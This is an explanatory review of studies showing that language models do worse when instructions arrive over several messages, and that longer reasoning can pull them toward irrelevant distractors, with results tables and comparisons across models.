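People often explain what they want a little at a time. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well models handle this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the message about melting arrives will calculate three hours, and must then give up that answer to reach the right one, five hours.

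Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. Listing all the pieces in one message kept about 95% of the original score, so rewording alone does not explain the drop. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting the instruction into just two messages was enough to cause the problem.

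The models could still do the tasks, but less reliably. Their scores in the best tenth of runs fell by 16%, while the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. The models often answered before they had all the details, guessing what was missing, and then built on that answer. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. They wrote longer replies, which tended to contain more guesses.

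Laban and colleagues then tried repeating the user's earlier information on four of the tasks:

| How the model received the details | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| List of all the pieces in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece at a time | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece at a time, with all earlier pieces repeated in each message | 61.8% | 65.3% |
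| One piece at a time, with a full recap at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |

The final recap restored about half of GPT-4o's lost performance, while repeating the earlier pieces in each message restored less than a fifth. The recap contained the same details as the single-message list, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with it. That difference must come from the earlier conversation, which contained the model's premature answers. When a conversation has gone wrong, a user may therefore do better to start a new one with all the details than to repeat them in the old one.

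*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that models rely too much on their earlier replies and that their accuracy in mathematics can fall when those replies stay in the context.

Some newer models are much less affected by added text. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026), models had to recognize when to decline to choose an answer to a medical question. Seeing the options one at a time rather than all at once lowered the score of Llama 3.1 70B by 29.4 points and GPT-4o by 16.8, but GPT-5.2 by only 2.3.

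*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that models performed worse over several messages, whether or not they could look things up in documents. A strong model could lose its entire lead over weaker ones. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. But the follow-ups were different requests, and the model that judged the answers had no access to evidence from earlier turns, so the conversation itself may not have caused the drop.

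### When longer reasoning picks up a distractor

Reasoning protected models from their earlier mistakes in the running-total task, but it can also give them more opportunity to use irrelevant text. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions with distracting text added. In one type, the user has an apple and an orange, several sentences about probabilities follow, and the model has to say how many fruits the user has, which is always two.

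The researchers varied the amount of reasoning in two ways. In one, they asked the model for either more or less thinking and gave it a limit on reasoning tokens. In the other, they let the model decide how much to reason, took five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones.

Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% as its reasoning got longer, whichever method the researchers used. Accuracy fell to about 80% when the distractors were snippets of code and the researchers asked for more reasoning. The model often wrote the simple answer in its reasoning, then returned to the distractors and tried to use them.

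Other models behaved differently. OpenAI's o3 was mostly not distracted by the probability sentences, and with code snippets it did better when told to reason more. With five probability sentences, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but it showed no such drop when the researchers set the amount of reasoning. Its long answers may therefore have been a sign that it was already confused.

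A familiar puzzle can also distract a model. In one question, researchers mentioned a room of people and the chance that two of them share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models often treated this as the famous birthday problem and began a complicated calculation, although the answer is one. o3 did better when the researchers added more distractors, apparently because these made the birthday problem harder to recognize.

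Extra reasoning can also lead a model to rely on plausible but unhelpful facts. When Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades from their habits without reasoning, it relied mostly on hours of study, which was the best predictor. With longer reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress. Showing it a few examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this.

Many other studies compare long and short answers without controlling the amount of reasoning. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 solved 93.3% of competition problems when its reasoning was of moderate length, but only 44.4% when it was among the longest tenth. Harder problems lead to longer reasoning, which could explain much of this gap. *Re²* (2026) controls for problem difficulty by comparing 128 answers to each problem, and it still found that longer answers were less often right. But its examples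 suggest that the model usually made a mistake early, then wrote a great deal without recovering from it.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that, in three models, longer reasoning made individual answers less consistent but improved the model's most common answer. More reasoning may therefore give worse results when a user takes a single answer, even though it helps when they take the most common of several.

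The accuracy lost to long reasoning varies so much between models that the loss can't be inevitable. Qwen3-30B-Thinking solved 84.4% of the competition problems when its reasoning was in the longest tenth, only a few points below its best. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.2 points lower at the highest reasoning effort than at the lowest, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored 2.2 points higher. But that paper's questions were about choices in long projects and had no planted distractors, so the results don't show whether the newest models would still count the fruit correctly after long reasoning.
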